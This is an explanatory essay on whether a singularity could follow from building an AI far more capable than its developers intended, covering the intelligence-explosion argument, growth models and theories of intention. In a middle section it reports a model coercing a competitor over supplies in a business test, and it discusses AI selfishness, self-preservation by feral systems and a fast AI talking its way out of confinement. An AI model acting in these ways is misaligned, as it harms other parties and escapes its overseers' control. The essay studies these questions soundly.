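# Whether a singularity could come from deliberately building an AI that exceeds what its designers intended

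## What a singularity is, and two ways AI could bring one about

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which artificial intelligence (AI) drives change so fast and far-reaching that people can neither predict nor control it. Most writers who expect a singularity think it will come through an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more capable one and their abilities rapidly rise far beyond those of humans. A less examined possibility is that people deliberately build a single AI system that turns out far more capable than they intended. The two possibilities rest on different premises, so an objection that defeats one may not defeat the other.

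### Where the word comes from

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through an obituary, *John von Neumann*, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on as before. He paraphrases the idea in one sentence, which does not mention thinking machines and comes just after a remark of von Neumann's that people might one day stop caring about abstract science.

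In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He expected people to build the first ultraintelligent machine, probably out of "vast artificial neural circuitry", and machines to design all the later ones. The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that Good did not use the word "singularity" for this.

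Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" with the creation of superhuman intelligence. In a 1983 essay quoted in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge predicted that the technical means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought von Neumann had probably had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge believed ordinary progress was not enough for a singularity, because without superhuman minds it would bring only "a glut of technical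 riches".

### Three meanings

By 2007 people were using the word "singularity" for at least three different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, distinguished them in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007).

In the first sense, the singularity is accelerating change. Technology helps people make more technology, so progress speeds up. In the strong version, it follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. The idea is older than computers. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) recounts how Henry Adams arrived at a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 by extrapolating from the growth of coal extraction. The idea's best-known modern advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects the singularity around 2045.

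The second sense is Good's intelligence explosion. In its strong version, each improvement in intelligence leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, much as in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence stops increasing only at physical limits.

The third is a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and Yudkowsky credits it to Vinge as the original meaning. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play at Deep Blue's level. By the same reasoning, nobody can foresee what a mind well above the human level will do. (Anyone could have predicted that Deep Blue would beat an amateur, though, so the horizon hides the moves better than it hides the result.)

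Yudkowsky mainly argues that the mild forms of these claims support one another, while the strong forms conflict. For example, a forecaster who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099 assumes that the future stays predictable, which contradicts the horizon view, and that smarter-than-human designers will not make the curve steeper, which contradicts the explosion view.

Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses a stricter definition borrowed from mathematics, in which a singularity is infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time. Walsh illustrates this with two functions. The function 1/(1 − t) goes to infinity as t approaches 1, so it has a singularity there. The function 2^t, which describes steady doubling, grows very fast but is finite at every moment. Steady doubling of machine intelligence would therefore never produce a singularity in this sense,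 but doubling that speeds up could. If the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent this, but he notes that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that the result could still look much like a singularity.

David Chalmers, one of the first philosophers to treat the subject at length, reserves the word in *The Singularity* (2010) for an intelligence explosion that runs by Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite. That suits his topic, but it would rule out a second route by definition, because Good's mechanism requires rounds of redesign. *Models of Singularity* (2011) lists an intelligence explosion and the mere emergence of superintelligence as separate meanings. In what follows, "singularity" has the sense given at the start,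 which is close to Vinge's horizon. It refers to what happens to people's power to predict and control, whatever the cause.

The choice matters more than it used to, because the heads of AI companies now use the word freely. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as placing humanity in its "foothills". In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that "the singularity is here" (*Import AI 477*, 2026). He had considerable evidence, including AI systems that supplied the core insights in solutions to longstanding mathematical problems. But he forecast a faster pace of science, and he asked his audience for foresight and restraint in sharing the benefits.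 Foresight is useful only before a horizon past which prediction fails, so Clark's claim is mainly about accelerating change. The journalist Harsh Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made the same distinction in a reply to Altman: "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity."

### Superintelligence and the levels below it

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all intellectual domains. Chalmers places it at the top of three levels:

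- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Other writers set different thresholds. Hutter calls AI+ "super-intelligence" and the level above it "hyper-intelligent." Two people can therefore agree about what every existing machine can do and still disagree about whether superintelligence has arrived.

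A system does not rank higher on Chalmers's scale just because it runs faster. Vinge made a similar distinction between "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human one that runs much faster, and "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching one human insight. He still thought weak superhumanity could be dangerous, because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers would eventually talk his way out.

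All these levels assume that intelligence can be compared between systems. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticizes *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Kurzweil's books on this point, because both men seem to assume a single scale on which every mind has a place, and neither discusses intelligence at any length. Chalmers grants that someone might deny there is such a scale and adopts one as a simplification. This leaves out how much a system's abilities can differ between fields. Clark says that AI systems now write software better than the vast majority of software engineers, but that doesn't show how they compare with people in other trades. A system could likewise far exceed its designers' aims in mathematics and fall short of them in everything else. The words "virtually all" in the definition exclude such a system from superintelligence.

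### How people build a present-day model

The leading AI systems are artificial neural networks, which are very long calculations containing billions or more adjustable numbers. Training automatically adjusts those numbers until the model scores well on a chosen measure. For a language model, a program has the network guess the next word or piece of a word in a text and compares the guess with the actual text. It then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each number would have improved the guess, and adjusts the number accordingly. Over a vast number of guesses, the network becomes good at predicting text and acquires grammar, facts and some ability to reason. In later rounds it attempts tasks such as programming exercises, another program or a person scores the attempts, and the adjustments favour whatever led to high scores. The developers choose the data, the measure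 of success and the amount of computing power. They do not write the resulting abilities by hand and cannot identify them by inspecting the numbers, so they learn what a model can do largely by testing it. In ordinary use the numbers then stay fixed, and the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) answers no partly because AI cannot yet "learn" on the run.

### The two routes

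On the recursive route, people build a machine good enough at AI research to design a better one, which then designs an even better one, and the singularity comes after many such rounds. No person designs the systems that finally escape human prediction and control.

On the single-system route, people deliberately build one system that turns out far more capable than they intended. It is capable enough to bring about the singularity without any redesign by machines.

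Writers on AI safety recognise that the first route is not the only fast one. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, defines a "hard takeoff" as a sudden transition to superintelligence and says it does not require recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself or builds a successor that then does the same. Yudkowsky, long the best-known advocate of the idea that recursive self-improvement would drive the transition, now thinks that ordinary improvement of AI by humans may produce leaps big enough to reach superintelligence first. Nate Soares describes a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities quickly spread to many new domains. His model is human intelligence, which works for physics and software engineering although natural selection never "trained" anyone for either.

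None of this is the single-system route defined above. A leap that human developers planned for would be sudden without exceeding anyone's intentions, and a sharp left turn might widen a system's abilities without ending anyone's control. These ideas do show that the speed of a transition is a separate question from whether it involves recursion.

### What people set out to build, and what they get

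Vinge named four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. People may develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, may "wake up". Links between people and computers may become so close that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists may find ways to improve the natural human intellect. Hutter includes the awakening of the Internet in his list of paths to a singularity, but he doubts the biological path because physical and biological limits probably prevent drugs and genetic engineering from leading to one.

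Only the first of Vinge's four paths involves people setting out to build an AI, and even they may get something other than what they wanted. So it helps to ask separately whether people built the AI deliberately and whether anyone intended the result, which here means an intelligence beyond the human level.

| | Someone intended the superhuman result | Nobody intended it |
|---|---|---|
| **People set out to build an AI system** | Good's first ultraintelligent machine: people try to build a machine that outthinks everyone, and succeed | Vinge's surprised researchers: they make a small adjustment to a feeble model and get a superhuman one |
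| **Nobody set out to build an AI system** | Intelligence amplification as a deliberate goal: engineers improve the links between people and computers until the users are superhuman | Vinge's networks that "wake up": people built them to connect computers |

The relevant cell is the upper right one, where people built the AI deliberately but did not intend the result. Vinge mentions this case only in an aside. He writes that the event that sets off the singularity will probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers, and imagines them protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters". He doesn't explain how a small adjustment could have such a large effect. He also expects an "intellectual runaway" to accompany the event, so he may be describing the recursive route, started by accident. His example would fit the single-system route only if the tweaked model brought on the singularity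 through its own abilities, before it or any other machine had designed a successor.

The lower row shows that the table sorts by intention rather than technology. Vinge wanted researchers to pursue intelligence amplification knowingly, as a path to the singularity, and work done that way would belong on the left. He also observed that most of the people who advance it do not recognise it for what it is. Their work belongs on the right, beside the networks, even though it uses the same hardware. The waking network is the furthest of the four from any designer's plan, so it is a poor test of the single-system route, because nobody had a level of intelligence in mind for it to exceed.

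The border of the upper right cell also shifts, depending on what the developers intended. A laboratory that aims at superintelligence and achieves it belongs on the left, even if the result astonishes everyone else. When Good wrote, almost any machine of superhuman ability would have far exceeded its builders' aims. In 2026, Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day to concentrate on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. A system must be more capable to exceed the intentions of developers with such ambitious goals.

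## What it means for a machine to exceed its designers' intentions

The philosophy of action resolves the apparent contradiction in deliberately building something one did not intend by separating an act from its descriptions. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, observed that a single action has many descriptions, and that a person may know what he is doing under one but not another. In her example, reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, a man knows that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank belongs to Smith. Sawing a plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action here. He can give a reason for sawing a plank, but if asked why he is sawing Smith's plank, he can only answer that he did not know he was. For Anscombe, an action is intentional under the descriptions for which it makes sense to ask the agent's reason.

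Ferrero's *Intention* discusses an example from Donald Davidson, who took over this idea. A man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man flipped the switch intentionally, and flipping it was the same action as alerting the prowler, but it does not follow that he alerted the prowler intentionally. Alerting the prowler is still something he did, because people do whatever their actions cause.

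A developer who starts a training run may be in the same position. "Running this training process" and "making a machine that outthinks everyone" can describe the same act, but the act is intentional only under the first description. In that case, the developer built the machine deliberately, even though nobody intended a machine like that.

Training leaves a lot of room for a machine to exceed its designers' intentions. Anscombe asks how a man who directs a project without seeing it can know what is going on if his workers do not carry out his orders. An AI developer knows less than this man, because the man gave orders for the work and the developer only sets a test that the result must pass.

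Every product has some features that nobody intended, such as the squeak of a saw. A machine exceeds its designers' intentions only if it has more of something than they intended, so judging whether it does requires establishing what they intended.

### What developers aim at and what they only expect

In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, Duff tests whether people intend an effect by asking whether their action would be at least partly a failure without it. Suppose a man desperate to leave London boards the first available plane, knowing that it is going to Manchester, which he dislikes. If it lands at Luton instead, his action has not failed, so he never intended to go to Manchester, although he was certain that he would. Wanting an effect does not make it intended either, because people may welcome a side effect that they did nothing to bring about.

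Results can then be sorted by what the agent had in mind beforehand. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham imagined different states of mind for Walter Tyrrel, who shot and killed William II of England during a stag hunt. The table uses three of Bentham's versions. Its "foreseen" case adapts an example of Roderick Chisholm's, which Duff discusses, by making Tyrrel the hunter.

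| Kind of result | Tyrrel and the king | A laboratory and a superhuman system |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | He shoots in order to kill the king | It trains a model in order to get a superhuman system |
| Foreseen | He shoots at a stag, knowing that the shot will also kill the king | It wants a research assistant, but is sure the training will produce something superhuman |
| Permitted | He shoots at a stag, though he sees he is as likely to kill the king | It wants a research assistant, thinks a superhuman system is possible, and goes ahead |
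| Unforeseen | He never thinks of the king's death, or sees no danger of it | Nobody thinks of the possibility, or everyone dismisses it |

Bentham called a consequence "obliquely" intentional if the agent thought it likely but did not act for its sake. On that usage, a laboratory that thought superintelligence likely would have intended it, at least obliquely, so the result would hardly exceed the laboratory's intentions. Duff's stricter usage suits this question better, because overshoot is the amount by which a system's abilities exceed those its developers aimed at, and a side effect is not part of the aim, even when it is certain.

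Even under the stricter usage, the laboratory is not excused for harms it foresaw. Duff argues that people bring about foreseen harms intentionally, and must answer for them, even when they did not intend them. Philosophers disagree about whether such harms are brought about intentionally. Anscombe imagines a man who pumps water into a house, knows that it is poisoned, and says he is only doing his job. She holds that this answer is not the kind of reason that makes an action intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) maintains that such a man poisons the household intentionally without intending to. Anscombe also asks whether people can settle what their intentions are just by saying so, and the same question applies to a company's announcements about what it intends.

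### The circuit that became a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which what the designer wanted, what the test rewarded and what the process produced all differed. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady rate. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so he tried to evolve an oscillator without one. He built a board on which a computer could connect ten transistors in different ways by opening and closing electronic switches. An evolutionary algorithm scored many wirings on the real hardware, bred new ones from the higher scorers, and repeated the process.

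Layzell specified a steady output of 25 kilohertz, or 25,000 cycles per second. In preliminary trials he had rewarded only oscillation, and that did not work, because a network of transistors is extremely unlikely to oscillate by chance. To get evolution started, he also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. For frequencies above 60 hertz, the score was:

score = a + k × (f_min ÷ f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

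Here a is the average strength of the output and f is its average frequency, over 20 samples taken in 2 milliseconds. The lowest and highest frequencies sampled are f_min and f_max, and k is a constant. The last bracket is largest when the circuit hits the target frequency, and the ratio in front of it is less than 1 if the frequency varies. At 60 hertz or less, only a counted, so that 50-hertz mains hum would not be mistaken for oscillation. The formula does not depend on where the signal comes from.

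Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak, at 10 to 50 millivolts, and that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were probably amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and that the waves happened to be steady enough during the 2-millisecond test. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

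According to the original paper, the radio circuits passed Layzell's test without accomplishing the task he had set. Popular accounts differ. How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!* describes the system settling on "a reliable sine wave" almost indistinguishable from the output of an engineer's oscillator, which would make the radio an ingenious solution to the problem. Layzell knew that his formula rewarded noise, because he had designed it to, but he seems not to have foreseen that it would also reward radio receivers. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned of such gaps between what people put into a machine and what they want from it.

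### Four ways to exceed an intention

People who say that a machine went beyond what its designers intended may mean any of four things:

- It does its set task better than the designers could.
- It accomplishes the task by means they did not foresee.
- It gains abilities that nobody aimed at.
- It pursues a purpose that nobody chose.

A machine's performance exceeds its designers' intentions only when it is above the level they were aiming for, which may be far above their own. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than the people who designed it, but it doesn't really exceed their intentions, because they wanted it to be better than they were. It also uses the method they gave it, has no other abilities and pursues no goals. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned to play better than he did, but he intended that too.

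A machine can achieve what its designers intended by means they did not foresee. Bird and Layzell describe an earlier circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved to distinguish a 1-kilohertz signal from a 10-kilohertz one. It used none of the timing components an engineer would use and relied on a subtle electrical property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance. Engineers could already build a circuit for this job, so only the method went beyond what anyone had planned. Layzell's successful oscillators are another example. He and Bird could not work out exactly how the oscillators worked, and some stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby workbench was unplugged.

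Many of the circuits that failed at Layzell's task of oscillating gained an unintended ability to detect people. Their output voltage rose when a person's hand came close and stayed high while the hand was there. In a device that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958, metal threads grew between electrodes in a chemical solution. Pask rewarded the device with extra current, and in about half a day it learned to tell a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz one. Bird and Layzell present the two devices as the only ones known to have developed new senses in a way that resembles natural evolution. But Pask intended his device to detect sound, so only its structure was unplanned.

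A more consequential example came in 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its model Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at computer security tasks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained it on such tasks, and the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. The model probably exceeded its designers' intentions, though a company may hope for an ability that it does not train directly.

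The clearest examples of a purpose that nobody chose are still hypothetical. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich examine the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument for expecting advanced AI to become selfish. Hendrycks says that AI systems vary, some survive and spread better than others, and later systems inherit features from earlier ones. In his view, these conditions lead to natural selection, which usually favours selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that developers are more like animal breeders, who can select for docility. They accept Hendrycks's conclusion only for AI systems that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision. A feral program might be bad at everything people had wanted from it and still be good at preserving itself, so an AI can have an unchosen purpose without any of the other three kinds of excess.

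The comparison with breeding is only partly reassuring, because Layzell also used breeding, and the results that scored well on his formula were not always what he wanted.

It can be hard to tell from a machine's behaviour alone whether it is pursuing a purpose its designers didn't choose or using unforeseen means to pursue the one they gave it. Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) reports that in one business test the model made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies in order to control prices. If the model was told to make as much money as possible, it was pursuing its assigned purpose by ruthless means, but if it was told to trade fairly, the case for an unchosen purpose is stronger.

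Overshoot is only one way a machine can exceed its designers' intentions, and it concerns abilities. A system overshoots if it performs its set task better than its developers aimed for, or if it gains abilities outside that task that they did not aim for. A system can use means its developers did not foresee, or pursue purposes they did not choose, without overshooting.

### Hard cases

A laboratory that sets out to build a superintelligence and succeeds has not exceeded its intentions by Duff's test, because anything less would have been a failure. The system could still pursue a purpose that nobody chose, so the result may be a disaster even if the system has the abilities the laboratory wanted.

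If a laboratory tries to build a research assistant and gets a superintelligence, that is overshoot, because an ordinary assistant would have fully met its aim. It is overshoot whether the laboratory foresaw the result, permitted it or never thought of it. The danger differs between these cases, because a laboratory that foresees a superintelligence can prepare for it or call off the training.

A laboratory that hopes for a surprise is harder to classify. Bentham imagines Tyrrel aiming to hit the king in the hand, the leg or both, "as it might happen", and calls such an intention indiscriminate. Similarly, a laboratory might train a very large model just to see what it can do, with superintelligence among the outcomes it is trying for. If it gets a superintelligence, it has not overshot. But if the researchers had in mind something like an unexpected talent for chemistry, it has, because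 they intended a surprise but not a superintelligence, even though the same system is both. A laboratory also overshoots if it gets a superintelligence while working towards a research assistant and idly hoping for more, because that hope is only what Bentham calls a "bare wish".

The most realistic case in 2026 is a company that wants to build superintelligence eventually but expects its next model to be only modestly better than the last. If that model turns out to be superintelligent, Anscombe's account suggests that it has exceeded the company's intentions, even though the company always wanted superintelligence. Anscombe argues that people cannot be doing one thing in order to achieve another if they accept that the first will not lead to the second. Engineers who believe that this model will fall far short of superintelligence are therefore not training it in order to make it superintelligent,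 even if they see it as a step towards a later model that will be.

In an example from Davidson, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that he could loosen his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand loosens. He got what he wanted, but he did not let go intentionally. Similarly, the company's long-term ambition does not make this particular superintelligence intended. The right standard is what the developers were aiming for with this system, and the model has exceeded it. Even very ambitious companies can therefore build something far beyond what they meant to, though as their targets for each new model rise, a smaller overshoot is enough to reach superintelligence.

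## The intelligence-explosion argument

In the recursive route, people try to make each AI system better than the last, and the systems then take over that work. Good's argument for it was that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Chalmers fills in a step that Good left out. If people designed the ultraintelligent machine, it is one of the machines that people can design. Since it can improve on all of those, it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

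An intelligence explosion would follow only if each machine designs the next one and the improvements don't shrink so fast that they add up to very little. I. J. Good thought it would "unquestionably" follow.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers turns the reasoning into an argument with three premises, using his levels of AI (human level), AI+ (beyond any human) and AI++ (superintelligence):

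1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion is that superintelligence will arrive within a few centuries. He chose these spans to be cautious. In 2010 he would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040.

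Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Defeaters may be situational, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage, or motivational, such as designers losing interest or somebody stopping them. The definition is deliberately narrow, because the argument would be empty if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) objects that human life may end long before any singularity. In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers accepts that this could happen, since he claims only that superintelligence will come if nothing like that prevents it.

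Chalmers has two arguments for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in the second argument. Intelligence may have evolved on very few planets, but anyone who wonders about it must live on one of them, so its appearance on Earth does not show that it was easy to produce. Chalmers now rests the premise mainly on brain simulation. He also measures intelligence only by behaviour, which avoids the objection that a machine might act intelligently without understanding anything. Some critics, including Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, reject the premise.

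The second premise relies on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making AI that yields more intelligent systems when people improve the method, which they can do easily. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because parents can't have cleverer children by getting better at reproducing. Brain simulation may not be extendible either, since a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. Programming, artificial evolution and machine learning are probably extendible. Developers can improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer, and the companies that train today's models do both.

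### The step from AI+ to superintelligence

The third premise is Good's argument with its conditions stated. Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and writes δ for the difference in intelligence between them. He argues that each system in the series can create another that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ. If δ is a ratio, the increases compound. If each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations would multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold.

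This depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that whenever designers become more intelligent, they become better at designing intelligent systems to the same degree. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine that people can build, and for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

The argument can start from any ability that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, so it does not need a single scale of intelligence. Chalmers's example is programming. If better programmers can build still better programmers, programming ability will explode, and any ability that rises along with it will explode too. It is an open question whether the ability to do science, wage war or make peace would rise with programming ability. Chalmers calls it a correlation obstacle when another ability fails to do so. An explosion might therefore produce a superhuman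 programmer that is mediocre at everything else. Chalmers also notes that in principle the process could begin with a machine well below the human level overall, if it were good enough at improving itself.

A teacher in one of his audiences parodied the argument by imagining that people train a "superteacher" who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. No one expects this. A teacher who is 10% better than another doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain limits what any pupil can learn. Defenders of the original argument can answer that machines have no fixed brain size, but they still have to show that proportionality holds for AI design even though it fails for teaching.

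### Faster minds and better minds

A speed explosion is a different process, in which the machines that design computers run on the computers they design. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, an AI researcher, argued that if computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and computers do the research, each doubling will take half as long as the last. Chalmers points out that this could happen without an intelligence explosion, because the designers might think faster without thinking better. An intelligence explosion could also happen at a constant computing speed.

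Hutter imagines a simulated society that runs faster and faster along with its whole simulated environment. The inhabitants would notice only that the outside world seemed to slow down. People outside would see activity that soon became too fast to follow and might look like noise. In that case, neither group would witness an explosion of intelligence.

Speed could still have much of the same effect. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in years, and puts it at least as far above humans as humans are above dogs. Running many copies may help too. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought estimates that the people behind the biggest advances in AI number only in the "double digits", whereas a company could run thousands or millions of copies of an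 AI researcher. This has begun on a modest scale. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Soni, Anthropic's main internal research platform, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

### A model of the growth

A simple equation shows how much depends on proportionality:

dA/dt = k × A^r

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A is AI ability and dA/dt is its growth rate. The constant k covers everything that AI does not improve, such as a fixed supply of computing power, and r measures the returns to research done by AI. If r is exactly 1, doubling the ability doubles the rate of progress, so every doubling takes equally long. If r is above 1, better AI speeds up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of further improvements, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, the speedup is too small to offset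 that difficulty, and each doubling takes longer.

Going from any level A to 2A takes time proportional to A^(1−r), so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
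| Third | 9.1 months | 12 months | 18.2 months |
| Fifth | 6.9 months | 12 months | 27.6 months |
| Tenth | 3.4 months | 12 months | 78 months |
| First ten together | 70 months | 120 months | 363 months |
| All doublings together | about 93 months | no limit | no limit |

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.871 times as long as the last, so the infinite series of doublings takes a total of 12 ÷ (1 − 0.871), or about 93 months. Ability would become infinite in under eight years. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. Ability still grows without limit, but a thousandfold increase takes 30 years, compared with six at r = 1.2. Even with diminishing returns, then, the model leads to superintelligence, but without an explosion and with decades for people to see it coming.

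Nothing real becomes infinite, so growth in the first case must eventually stop. In the model, the 21st doubling takes about three weeks and the 41st less than a day and a half. But a large training run can take months, and a chip factory takes years to build. At some point the designers would be waiting for hardware, energy or the results of experiments, and r would fall below 1. The physical limits on computation lie beyond that. The model does not show how many doublings would come before growth stalls, and that matters more than the infinity. Three doublings would produce a very good research assistant, while 20 would increase ability a millionfold.

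In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad gives a good reason not to extend growth curves too far. World population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a 1960 model predicted it would become infinite in 2026, but the actual figure that year is a little over eight billion. Thorstad uses this example to argue against forecasters such as Bostrom. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

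The numbers also depend on how one measures A. Walsh observes that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and Chalmers concedes that his argument will fail on some scales. The model is informative only if A stands for something people care about, such as the amount of research a system can do.

### Whether the returns diminish

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, because the easy discoveries are made first and the remaining ones are harder. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies put more people and money into chip research as its productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad thinks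 replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the machines would face the same shortage of easy discoveries.

This is good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but weaker evidence that r is below 1. Better drugs did not produce more pharmacologists, and until recently better chips did not produce more chip designers, so research effort in these fields grew only as fast as people paid for it. On the recursive route, research produces more and better researchers. Thorstad himself notes that some models of explosive growth, including one of Davidson's, already allow for falling productivity. The outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty, and the history of fields without this feedback doesn't show whether it would.

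Walsh uses a simple example to show how self-improvement could continue forever and achieve little. If each generation improves by half as much as the one before, the total improvement never exceeds twice the first. The computer scientist Drew McDermott used the same mathematics against Chalmers, who replied that his argument stipulates steps of at least a fixed amount, δ, so they cannot shrink in this way. That answers the charge of a logical mistake, but it doesn't show that real machines would improve by steps that large.

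Chalmers supports this with the example of Alan Turing. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet it was the difference between inventing the computer and inventing nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, before the easy discoveries had been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still couldn't have designed a computer, so the example undermines the link between intelligence and design ability that it is meant to support. Thorstad's argument is stronger. Chalmers wrote that he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, because he thinks the whole argument may depend on it.

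Walsh makes a related objection that being good at a task is different from being good at improving at it. His example in 2016 was that deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but recognising speech did nothing to improve deep learning, which was left to people. The objection has little effect on Chalmers's second premise, in which people extend the method, but it is a serious problem for the third. It is much weaker now, though, because AI systems write software and run experiments, which are the tasks that go into improving them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test at difficult points in real research sessions, where somebody had to decide what to try next. Anthropic's model Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time the following April.

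Thorstad's last argument about returns is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. Chess and Go programs gained rating points at a roughly constant rate while the computing power behind them multiplied, and weather forecasting and protein folding followed the same pattern. The chess example weakens the intelligence-explosion argument less than it seems to, because every extra 400 points on the usual rating scale multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady gain in points is exponential growth in those odds.

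He also challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. One candidate now is the length of the tasks that a model can complete, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures by how long the same tasks take a skilled person. The Next Web gives four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, about 240 times as long, and the doubling time has shortened from seven months to about four. Whether or not task length measures intelligence, it does measure how much work a person can hand over, which is closer to the A of the growth model.

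### Bottlenecks and ceilings

A process can slow down because of poor returns in one part, even if returns are good everywhere else. Thorstad borrows an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth stays the same, the whole process gets only ten times faster. AI research includes many steps that might not speed up, such as mining materials, building power plants and waiting for experiments to finish, and any one of them could hold back the rest.

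The need for experiments and computing power limits the speed-up but does not rule out a large one. AI research that went ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into a year, which might be enough for many of the purposes people have in mind when they talk about a singularity. Once the other parts of research are fast, researchers also have a strong reason to look for methods that need fewer experiments or less computing power.

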